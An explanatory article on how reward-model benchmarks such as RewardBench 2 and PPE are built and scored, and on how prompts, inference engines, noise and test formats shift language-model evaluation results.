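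The human-preference set uses human votes instead of a checker. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed language models. The answers come from 20 models, and the prompts cover more than 121 languages. The answer a voter liked less counts as wrong, even if it was more accurate.

Disagreement between people limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach. If 75% of voters preferred the same answer in each pair, a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random voter only 75% of the time. Frick and colleagues exclude tie votes when they compute accuracy. They also use each reward model to rank the 20 language models and compare this ranking with the one from the votes. Errors on single pairs can partly cancel out in a ranking, so a reward model may do much better on ranking than on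 accuracy.

RMB covers more kinds of use, with 49 scenarios, and includes both pairs and best-of-N items. Its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Language models wrote the answers and a language model judged which were better, so the score measures agreement with that judge. A reward model trained on labels from the same judge might have an advantage.

Malik and colleagues criticise both approaches because votes and judges' opinions are subjective, and the prompts in PPE's correctness set come from benchmarks that developers also use to test the finished policy. A developer who chooses a reward model by its score on MATH prompts, and then reports the policy's score on MATH, has in effect used the test to build the policy. They created RewardBench 2 to try to avoid both problems.

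### The six domains of RewardBench 2

The team started from unreleased user prompts collected for WildChat and sorted them with software that rates text quality and topic, followed by manual inspection. They compared the prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks and found no overlap. About 3,000 candidates yielded a final set of 1,865 prompts, of which about 70% came from users:

| Domain | Prompts | Source | Wrong answers | Check |
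| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Users | Contain factual errors | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Users, with an added constraint | Violate the constraint | A program |
| Math | 183 | Users | Reach the wrong result | Majority vote, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing set | Comply with a request they should decline | A language model with rubrics, then by hand |
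| Focus | 495 | Users | Answer a slightly different prompt | Of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | The team, with help from AI models | Are plainly incorrect | By hand |

Some wrong answers in Factuality came from models responding normally, and others from models that the team had told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each item, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

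Malik and colleagues also tested natural and planted errors separately. Reward models were least accurate when all the wrong answers had natural errors, which supports Frick and colleagues' objection to planted errors. Malik and colleagues still kept both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

The version of GPT-4o that labelled the answers scores only 56.8% in the Factuality domain. It apparently judges answers differently when it labels them for accuracy than when it rates or ranks them. Agreement between two language models is therefore a rather weak basis for the labels, and mislabelled items seem most likely in this domain.

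To test precise instruction following, the team added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to users' prompts and used a program to check which answers complied. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so that they are similar in quality apart from the constraint. Otherwise, a reward model might have to choose between a poor answer that complies and an excellent one that doesn't, and it is unclear which should score higher. For the same reason, the team removed constraints that ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

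Several models answered each Math question five times, and the most common answer was provisionally treated as correct. This fails if most models make the same mistake, and automatic comparison was also unreliable with units and rounding, so the team checked every item by hand. One question gives a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response classifies it as acute and scalene, while the incorrect ones classify it as obtuse, two of them after stating that 80° is more than 90°.

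Each Safety item has one answer that correctly declines and three that comply. In one example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Most recent language models decline such requests, so the team got the wrong answers from older or deliberately less safe models, sometimes with special instructions. They excluded categories where people disagree about the right behaviour. Since the correct answer always declines in some form, a reward model that always favoured refusals would probably do well. The 250 harmless requests in the first RewardBench would have revealed this bias.

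For Focus, a language model rewrote the user's prompt, and the wrong answers respond to the rewritten versions. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effects on the environment, postwar relations and public opinion. These may be good essays, so a reward model has to compare each answer with the original prompt.

The answers in the full set come from 20 language models, plus some written by people. Variety matters because reward models tend to favour text from the model they were built on. If most of the correct answers came from Llama, a Llama-based reward model would have an unearned advantage. The team tested for this bias with 977 prompts and answers from eight models. They compared ranks because raw scores are not comparable across reward models. Reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from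 their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did.

### One right answer among four

Outside the Ties domain, each item has one chosen and three rejected answers. The reward model scores all four separately and gets a point only if the chosen answer scores highest. If the chosen answer scores 2.1 and the rejected answers score 1.9, 0.4 and 2.3, the model gets no point, even though the chosen answer beat two of the three rejected ones. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 25%, compared with 50% when each item has only two answers.

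This format is much harder even if the answers are no more difficult to compare. A reward model that scores the correct answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, since a correct answer that scores low tends to fall below several wrong answers at once, so the real drop would be smaller. Still, some of the roughly 20-point drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 probably comes from the format rather than from harder material.

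The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, but each domain contributes one sixth of the score, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

### The Ties score

Some prompts have many correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". Ordinary ranking accuracy cannot check this because it requires a single best answer.

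Malik and colleagues use two conditions. Let $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ the highest score among the wrong ones. The first condition is that every correct answer beats every wrong one:

$$c_{\min} > w_{\max}.$$

The second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}.$$

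With two correct answers and one wrong one, this gives:

| Correct answers | Wrong answer | All correct answers on top? | Gap to the wrong answer | Spread of correct answers | Gap larger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 and 3.5 | 1.0 | Yes | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 4.0 and 1.5 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 4.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 | No | −0.5 | 3.5 | No |

The reward model in the second row scores both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between the two correct answers is far larger than the gap between the lower-scoring correct answer and the wrong one. In RLHF, this would push a policy towards always answering "red". The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two conditions, so this case earns only partial credit.

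Both sides of the second condition are differences between scores on the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score or doubling every score leaves the result unchanged. This is sensible because Bradley-Terry training does not determine a reward model's zero point.

Random scores rarely meet the first condition when there are many answers. With seven correct and thirteen wrong answers, they would meet it once in 77,520 attempts on average. RewardBench 2's 25% chance level therefore applies only to the other five domains, and a reward model that guessed throughout would average somewhat less than 25% across all six.

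### Testing a generative reward model

A generative reward model, unlike a scalar one, needs instructions on what to judge and how to report it. RewardBench 2 allows two methods, ranking and rating. In ranking, the model receives the prompt and all four answers and picks the best. In rating, it receives one answer at a time and gives it a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, and the software then compares the ratings. According to the instructions on ecosyste.ms, Ties always uses ratings because some of its prompts have more than 20 answers.

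Malik and colleagues found that language models using the rating method often gave several answers in an item the same rating. If the correct answer ties with one wrong answer for the top rating, the model earns half a point. A three-way tie earns a third, and a four-way tie earns a quarter, the same as guessing. On Ties, equal ratings could even help, since a judge that gives every rainbow colour a 10 has no spread among the correct answers.

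Answer order matters only when the model sees several answers together. Language models used as judges can favour a position, such as the first. The RewardBench 2 data keeps the chosen answer in a separate list. If a program put this list before the rejected answers, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Shuffling the answers reduces that judge's score to 25%. PPE also shuffles the two answers in each of its pairs.

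Shuffling removes the unfair advantage, but the bias still lowers accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the first of four answers regardless of content on one item in five and is right on 80% of the rest. With shuffled answers, it scores 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 80% = 69%.

The wording of the instructions also has a large effect. In Frick and colleagues' correctness test, Claude 3.5 scored 68% with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard and 59% with AlpacaEval's, two benchmarks that use language models as judges. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran each generative model with both methods and reported the better result. This is reasonable while nobody knows the best way to prompt a judge, but it gives generative models two attempts and scalar models only one. However, some providers' safety filters may have blocked part of the Safety domain, which would lower their models' scores.

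### Results by domain

These were some of the leading models when the RewardBench 2 paper came out in June 2025, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| Model | Generative? | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Yes | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | No | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
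| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | No | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Ai2's Llama-3.1-70B reward model | No | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 64.9 | 56.8 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

Precise instruction following is the weakest domain for every model in the table. Many reward models score around 40%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A short program can check most of the constraints in these instructions, so developers who care about them would do better to use the program as the reward, as Tülu 3 did.

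The top average rose to 84.1 in the revised paper. Malik and colleagues published the benchmark at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The averages in the table are too close to rank the leading models with confidence. With 160 prompts and a score near 42%, the standard error for the precise instructions domain is 3.9 points. The standard error of the average across domains is a little over one point, and the top eight models in the June 2025 ranking are within two points of each other. All the models are tested on the same prompts, so comparing two models prompt by prompt would be somewhat more precise.

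The leader also depends on how the domains are weighted. If every prompt counted equally, QRM-Gemma-2-27B would score 83.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview 78.9, reversing their order. Gemini ranks first because of its scores on precise instructions and Math, which have few prompts but each count for a sixth of the average.

Domain scores are more useful than the average for choosing a reward model. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the benchmark, similarly recommends looking at the dimensions that matter most to the user.

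Training also affects the domain scores differently. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models, varying the starting model and the preference data. Their best reward model that started from the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B and was trained on the Tülu 3 preference pairs scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus. With pairs from Skywork, another collection, the scores were 62.9% and 93.7%. Training on both sets gave 73.3% and 88.9%, close to the better result in each domain.

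A reward model's scores also depend on the model it is built from. On Math, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, slightly more than the 69.9% of one built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A reward model can also inherit its starting model's weaknesses. Tülu 3 lost safety points in the training stages after instruction tuning, and reward models built on those later stages scored about 86% on Safety, compared with 89.8% for one built on the instruction-tuned model.

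### Do the test sets agree?

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their reward models on several benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with their scores on RM-Bench, 0.95 with those on PPE's correctness set and 0.89 with those on its human-preference set, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This suggests that the choice of benchmark hardly matters.

But three of the 17 were poor reward models included as controls, with RewardBench 2 scores between 6 and 41. Any benchmark would rank them at the bottom, which raises the correlation. When calculated from the published scores of the other 14, the correlation is about 0.78 with RM-Bench and only 0.46 with the human-preference set. Those 14 all score between 59.5% and 63.5% on human preference, so small differences can easily change their order. The benchmarks therefore agree only moderately on reward models good enough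 that someone might use them, and human votes seem to measure something partly different from correctness.

Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other developers' models than for the RewardBench team's own. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. PPE and RewardBench 2 both use best-of-N sampling and RLHF to test whether benchmark scores predict the quality of a policy.

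### Other objects to score

All these sets use finished text answers to a prompt. Others apply the same method to images, single steps in a chain of reasoning, and answers based on retrieved documents. AgentRewardBench (2025) tests automatic judgements of a web agent's whole sequence of actions on websites. Such a run can go well for twenty steps and then fail, which makes it harder to label than a wrong arithmetic answer.

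Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, present MRMBench, which doesn't use wrong answers. They freeze a reward model and train a small classifier on the list of numbers from which the model normally computes its score. The classifier predicts human labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with two labels per dimension in the easy version and three in the hard version. The best of the 8B models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, compared with 75.2% and 62.0% for a baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method can reveal that a reward model represents, say, correctness poorly, which a single score would hide. However, a successful classifier shows only that the information is present, and the reward model may not use it when computing a score. Some accuracies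 also look suspicious. Five reward models get exactly 90.9% on the easy version of complexity, which is what would happen if the classifier always chose the more common label and that label made up 90.9% of the test.

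## Repeat measurements: what moves a score when the model stays the same

A finished model's parameters don't change, so any difference between two of its scores on the same benchmark comes from the measurement. Some differences are small. Malik and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores for 17 of their reward models in two separate tables, and each model's two scores differ by at most 0.6 points. But a new prompt, different software or another test format can change a score by 10 points or more, which is far more than the gaps between the leading reward models.

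### Prompts and answer checkers

In 2023, Clémentine Fourrier and colleagues at Hugging Face compared three programs for running MMLU: the benchmark's original code, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. The programs gave the same models widely different scores and even ranked them differently, as Biderman and colleagues recount. Biderman and colleagues later measured the effect of the prompt format by running five base models on MMLU without worked examples, once with answer letters and once with a hybrid of the letter and cloze formats:

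| Model | Hybrid (%) | Letters (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27.6 | 24.5 | −3.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 25.4 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.8 | 41.3 | +1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 58.6 | +10.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.7 | 67.1 | +7.4 |

The reported margin of error for each score is at most 0.8 points, but Mistral-7B gains 10.3 points from the change of format. No single correction would make the two columns comparable, because the weaker models lose points with letters and the stronger ones gain them.

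Differences in prompt format cause trouble when developers copy scores from each other's papers. Biderman and colleagues tried to reproduce the published ARC-Challenge scores of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2 70B. They could match the scores with the letter format but not with the cloze format, so they concluded that the developers had probably used letters without saying so. Anyone who compared Mixtral's published score with another model's cloze score would have credited Mixtral with a large advantage that came from the prompt. Sometimes nobody outside the company can rerun the test. The team behind the first Llama models had to copy the scores of PaLM and Chinchilla because neither model was publicly available.

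In mathematics benchmarks, errors in the program that checks the answers can also affect a score. In February 2025, Hugging Face corrected its Open LLM Leaderboard using a new checker, Math-Verify. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". Replacing it with one that interprets both as numbers raises the model's score, although its output is the same. A language model used as the checker can also make mistakes, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did when Malik and colleagues had it compare answers with the reference to build the Math domain of RewardBench 2.

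### Inference engines

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's parameters and computes its output. Two engines should give nearly the same result, but the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes some large differences. The team used lm-evaluation-harness to test its own multilingual models and several others. On the translation benchmark FLORES-200, some models scored around 30–40 BLEU with the Transformers library but only around 10–20 with vLLM, a faster engine. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

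Other differences between engines and library versions were sometimes below 1–2%. Rounding could explain differences of that size, because engines add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the token probabilities. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model writes, and then the rest of the answer changes too. Rounding is unlikely to halve a translation score, though, so the larger drops probably come from a fault in how the engine ran those models.

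The Salamandra team therefore avoided vLLM and published the random seed and library versions it used. A developer who needs vLLM's speed can first run a few hundred items on both engines. If the scores differ by more than a point or two, the developer can often find the cause by reading some of the outputs.

On tests where a language model grades open answers, the team also asked each question in three wordings and reported how much the grades varied. Suppose the three answers get 5, 4 and 3 points. Their mean is 4 and their variance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Another model with three grades of 4 has the same mean but a variance of 0, so its performance depends less on the wording.

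### Signal and noise

Even with the same prompt and software, a benchmark may be too noisy to show which of two models is better. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at Ai2, 2025) proposes measuring this noise by comparing scores across the last few checkpoints of a training run, which are versions of the model saved during training. These versions are almost the same model, so most of the variation in their scores is noise. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters, scores on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 points.

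Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with the signal, which is the spread between different models. Let $m_{\max}$, $m_{\min}$ and $\bar m$ be the highest, lowest and mean final scores of a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation. Let $s$ and $\bar c$ be the standard deviation and mean of the scores of one model's last checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(m_{\max} - m_{\min})/\bar m}{s/\bar c}.$$

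Suppose three models score 30, 33 and 36, and the last five checkpoints of the middle one score 32, 33.5, 32.5, 34 and 33. The signal is 6/33 = 0.18. The checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.79, so the noise is 0.79/33 = 0.024 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 7.6.

A more obvious way to measure noise is to train the same model several times. To check their shortcut of using late checkpoints instead, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also tended to vary a lot between late checkpoints ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86). Late checkpoints are a reasonable substitute and require no extra training.

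The signal-to-noise ratio matters most when developers use small models to make decisions about large ones. A team choosing between two training datasets might train a small model on each, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the higher score. To test this approach, Heineman and colleagues used models of several sizes trained on 25 datasets, which gives 300 pairs of datasets. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the same dataset produces the higher-scoring model at both small and large sizes. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, and much more weakly with signal or noise alone.

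Replacing the usual metric with bits per byte on the correct answer raised the ratio for most benchmarks. Below, the ratios are for models with one billion parameters, and the decision accuracy is for predicting the order of those models from models with 150 million parameters:

| Benchmark | SNR, usual metric | SNR, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
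| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| MBPP (Python code) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

With the usual metric, a team that chose datasets by GSM8K scores would have done slightly worse than by tossing a coin. Models this small solve almost none of the problems, so a few lucky answers can decide their order. If 25 equally good models differed only by normally distributed noise, their highest and lowest scores would be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, so any ratio of that gap to the noise's standard deviation below about 4 is poor evidence that the models differ at all.

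Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. However, the formula for decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models, so the 76.7% for GSM8K seems to mean that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. This doesn't show that the chosen dataset produces a model that solves more problems. A higher ratio also doesn't always lead to better decisions. On ARC-Easy, the ratio triples while decision accuracy stays at 93.0%.

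A smaller test set can be more reliable than a larger one. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that using only the top 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full benchmark. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also helped. With scores measured in bits per byte, it raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

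### Three tests called RewardBench 2

Reward models have the same problem with prompts and software, and some of the differences between published scores come from researchers running different tests under one name. Malik and colleagues report a score of 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, a study of the reasons that generative reward models give, report 90.1. A third version appears in *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of instructions for such models:

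| | Malik and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test item | One correct answer and three wrong ones | One correct answer and one wrong one | One correct answer and three wrong ones |
| Ties | Included | Dropped | Dropped |
| Items | 1,865 | Three pairs from each of the other prompts | 1,263, after setting 500 aside |
| Score | Average of six domains | Share of all pairs | Average of five domains over three runs |

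Dropping the Ties domain explains almost none of Gemini's 10.6-point gain. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini averages 79.2 over the other five domains, or 80.4 if every prompt counts equally, as it does when all pairs are pooled. Most of the remaining gap of about 10 points probably comes from comparing two answers at a time instead of four.

If comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 90% would become 0.90³ ≈ 73% with four answers, because the correct answer has to beat three wrong ones. Gemini scores higher, at 80.4%, which suggests that its errors cluster. For example, a terse correct answer may lose to all three wrong ones, which counts as three errors in the pairwise test but only one in the four-answer test.

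Gemini gets 9.9% of pairs wrong. If its errors always came in threes, all on the same prompt, it would score 90.1 in both formats. If it never made more than one error per prompt, the errors would affect 29.7% of prompts, and it would score 70.3 with four answers. The real result is about halfway between these extremes. This calculation holds only if Gemini applies the same standard to pairs as to groups of four, which it may not do.

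Lai and colleagues treat the three pairs from a prompt as independent samples. An error bar calculated on that assumption would be too narrow, by a factor of up to √3 ≈ 1.7 if the three results always agreed.

The format cannot explain every difference, though. RRM-32B, a generative reward model, scores 88.5 in Lai and colleagues' test and 60.2 in Yue and colleagues' test, or about 62 if every prompt counts equally. With four answers instead of two, a pairwise score of 88.5 would fall to 65.5 at the lowest, if the model never made more than one error per prompt, so something else must also have lowered the score. Yue and colleagues used one prompt for all models rather than the prompts in the developers' papers, and generally switched off thinking mode. In their test of Qwen3-8B, switching thinking on raised the average from 57.0 to 67.6 and the Math score from 59.0 to 85.1.

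The instructions can have an even larger effect. Yue and colleagues had a language model write a set of instructions for each domain, using 100 labelled cases, and then tested the judge on other cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 68.3 to 86.8, and its Safety score from 68.0 to 96.4, without any change to its parameters.

Some of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, because the 100 cases came from RewardBench 2. Instructions based on labelled Safety cases could easily include the rule that the correct answer is a refusal. The resulting score of 86.8 is not comparable with 84.1, the best score in Malik and colleagues' table, because only one of the two includes Ties.

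### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Another way to repeat a measurement is to change the test items without changing the right answers. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in 2025 with reWordBench, which uses paraphrases and typos. A rewrite that keeps the meaning doesn't change which answer is better, so nobody has to judge the pair again. A reward model that reverses its preference after such a rewrite must be wrong on one of the two versions. Malik and colleagues cite the study as evidence of the "surprising brittleness" of reward models.

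Overall accuracy can hide such reversals. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly before a rewrite and 88 afterwards. It may have changed its preference on only two pairs, or it may have lost ten correct rankings and gained eight. The model is much less stable in the second case, with 18 changed preferences, so a test of this kind should report the number of changes along with both accuracies.

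Malik and colleagues also compared several versions of their Factuality domain, which differed in whether the errors were natural or planted and whether all four answers came from one language model or several. Some versions were harder than others, but reward models' scores on them correlated at more than 0.85. These choices therefore change the scores but don't much affect how reward models rank on factuality.

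### Wrong labels

Some test items have the wrong answer marked as correct. If this is true of 5% of a benchmark, a model that knows every answer will score about 95%. Rerunning the benchmark won't reveal the problem, because the same items will be wrong each time.

The MMLU Redux project looked for such errors in MMLU, and Heineman and colleagues compared its findings with their signal-to-noise ratios. In 20 subjects, at least 5% of the items had errors. Ten of these were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios, which Heineman and colleagues take as evidence that a low ratio may indicate poor quality. This evidence is fairly weak, because two random groups of 20 from MMLU's 57 subjects would share about seven, and would share ten or more about 8% of the time. A low ratio could help an auditor decide where to look first, but many subjects with errors don't have one.

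For reward-model benchmarks, Malik and colleagues' control models provide an indirect check on the test labels. The team reversed the labels of preference pairs in the Tülu 3 training data and trained reward models on the result. One of these models scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, where guessing among four answers would score about 25. If most of the test labels were arbitrary, reversed training could not have pushed the score so low. But GPT-4o supplied most of the preferences in the training data and also helped label the Factuality items, so both could contain the same consistent error.

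### Training on the test

Contaminated training data can also raise a score. If some of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model trained on the test items may even score higher than one that answers every item correctly. Selection can raise a score even without contamination. A developer who trains 50 reward models and publishes the one with the highest RewardBench score has partly selected for luck and for the quirks of that benchmark.

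Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own. For 17 of the team's own models, the correlation was 0.97, and it is still about 0.90 without the three deliberately poor controls. The team calls the lower correlation for outside models a possible sign of "metric capture", and Ai2 also warned about contaminated models on the first RewardBench. The lower correlation doesn't prove that developers tuned their models to the first version, because outside models also differ more in size, training method and starting model, which could weaken the correlation by itself.

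The team's own models show how training data can favour one version. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B with the same learning rate and one pass over the data. One used only Skywork's preference pairs, a collection that they describe as curated to produce very high scores on existing benchmarks. The other used the Skywork and Tülu 3 pairs together:

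| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork only | 87.1 | 65.8 |
| Skywork and Tülu 3 | 85.9 | 68.0 |

A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have left out the Tülu 3 data. The two versions may measure different skills, since the second has a Factuality domain, where the Tülu 3 data helps most. The result therefore doesn't establish that the Skywork pairs contain test items. To check for that, someone would have to search the training pairs for RewardBench prompts and retrain without any matches.

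Repeating a test can show whether its scores are reliable, but not whether it measures the right thing. A model that has memorised the test will get the same high score on every run. A benchmark that scored each model by the number of letters in its name would have no noise and a wide spread between models, so its signal-to-noise ratio would be infinite.

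## Before-and-after comparisons: scoring fine-tuned models

Developers usually evaluate fine-tuning by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same benchmarks and attributing the difference in score to the training. But fine-tuning also changes which prompt format suits a model and how it phrases its answers, so a test that is fair to the base model may be unfair to the fine-tuned one.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that a model answers in its own words. It used lm-evaluation-harness and gave the models no worked examples. The base model Qwen2.5-14B came 2nd, but its instruction-tuned version came 24th, just below Pythia-12B, a much older base model. After every model was fine-tuned on the same NQ-Open training questions, the two versions of Qwen2.5-14B came 3rd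 and 4th, so instruction tuning had probably not erased many facts. The harness marks NQ-Open by exact match, and the instruction-tuned model more likely ranked low because it wrote whole sentences where the reference answer was a name or a date.

### What to hold equal

The chat template is the hardest thing to keep the same for both models. It wraps each turn in markers, and a fine-tuned model has learned to answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the markers, it may continue the question instead. A base model may never have seen them, so the template only adds unfamiliar text to its prompt. Using an identical prompt therefore favours one of the models, while using a separate format for each changes the prompt as well as the model. The safest solution is to run both models with and without the template and publish all four scores.

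If the base model gets five worked examples and the fine-tuned model gets none, the difference in score comes partly from the examples. With a chat template, the harness can put all the examples in one user turn or present them as earlier turns of a conversation, so the layout has to match across fine-tuned models too.

Answer extraction can also favour one model over the other. A base model that follows the format of the examples in its prompt will end with "The answer is 18", whereas a chat model may put 18 in bold or in a box. A fair extraction pattern accepts all of these formats. On log-likelihood tasks, both models need the same rule for length normalisation.

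If a fine-tuned model runs in thinking mode, the harness should remove the reasoning before it looks for the answer, or it may pick up a number from an abandoned attempt. If the model reaches the output limit while it is still reasoning, there is no answer to extract, and it gets the same zero as a model that could never solve the problem. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, allowed 3,072 tokens per answer in mathematics tests that included DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, while DeepSeek had allowed 32,768 in its own tests of those models.

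### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose a base model scores 62% on 1,000 questions and its fine-tuned version scores 65%. The two models answered the same questions, so their results can be paired:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model right | 575 | 45 | 620 |
| Base model wrong | 75 | 305 | 380 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

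Someone who sees only the two percentages has to treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.65 \times 0.35}{1000}} = 0.0215,$$

or 2.15 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so the fine-tuned model might be no better than the base model.

That calculation ignores the fact that hard questions tend to be hard for both models. To use this fact, give each question a value of +1 if only the fine-tuned model is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is (75 − 45)/1000 = 0.03, the same three points. Its standard error is

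$$\sqrt{\frac{(75 + 45)/1000 - 0.03^2}{1000}} = 0.0109,$$

or 1.09 points, and the interval shrinks to between 0.9 and 5.1 points. The 880 questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. If the models were equally good, the 120 disagreements would split as unevenly as 75 to 45 less than 1% of the time.

The harness reports a standard error for each model's score but not for the difference between two models. It can also save the result for every question, as Biderman and colleagues explain, which is all a paired comparison needs. Published tables rarely come with these per-question results, so readers usually have to rely on the wider interval calculated from the two separate standard errors.

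Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in a model's output. Biderman and colleagues reproduce two charts of GPQA scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models, one from a single run and the other from ten runs with 95% intervals. The two charts support very different conclusions about which models are better. When models sample their answers, a developer can average the scores from several attempts at each question before pairing.

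Some developers save computation by testing on a small subset of a benchmark's questions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that it often takes as many as 250 questions to consistently rank models with similar scores. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, more than half of the comparisons between instruction-tuned 8B models were unlikely to match the result on the full benchmark. In the example above, 250 questions would give a paired standard error of about 2.2 points, which is too large to confirm a three-point gain.

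### Development and unseen benchmarks

In practice, a team compares dozens of variants and keeps the best, which favours variants that scored well by chance. Suppose 20 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above the true level. A paired test between the winner and the base model on the same questions won't correct this, because the team chose the winner for its score on those questions.

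For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues therefore divided their benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite. They used the development suite to choose data and settings, and ran the unseen suite only on finished models. The unseen benchmarks test similar skills with different questions:

| Skill | Development benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
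| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Code | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |

If a gain on the development suite came from luck or the peculiarities of one benchmark, it should shrink on the unseen suite. IFEval-OOD is the clearest check because it works like IFEval but uses new constraints. The finished models did far worse on it than on IFEval, which suggests that some of their skill at following instructions was specific to IFEval's constraints. An unseen suite loses its value once developers start choosing models by it, so other teams can't rely on this one indefinitely.

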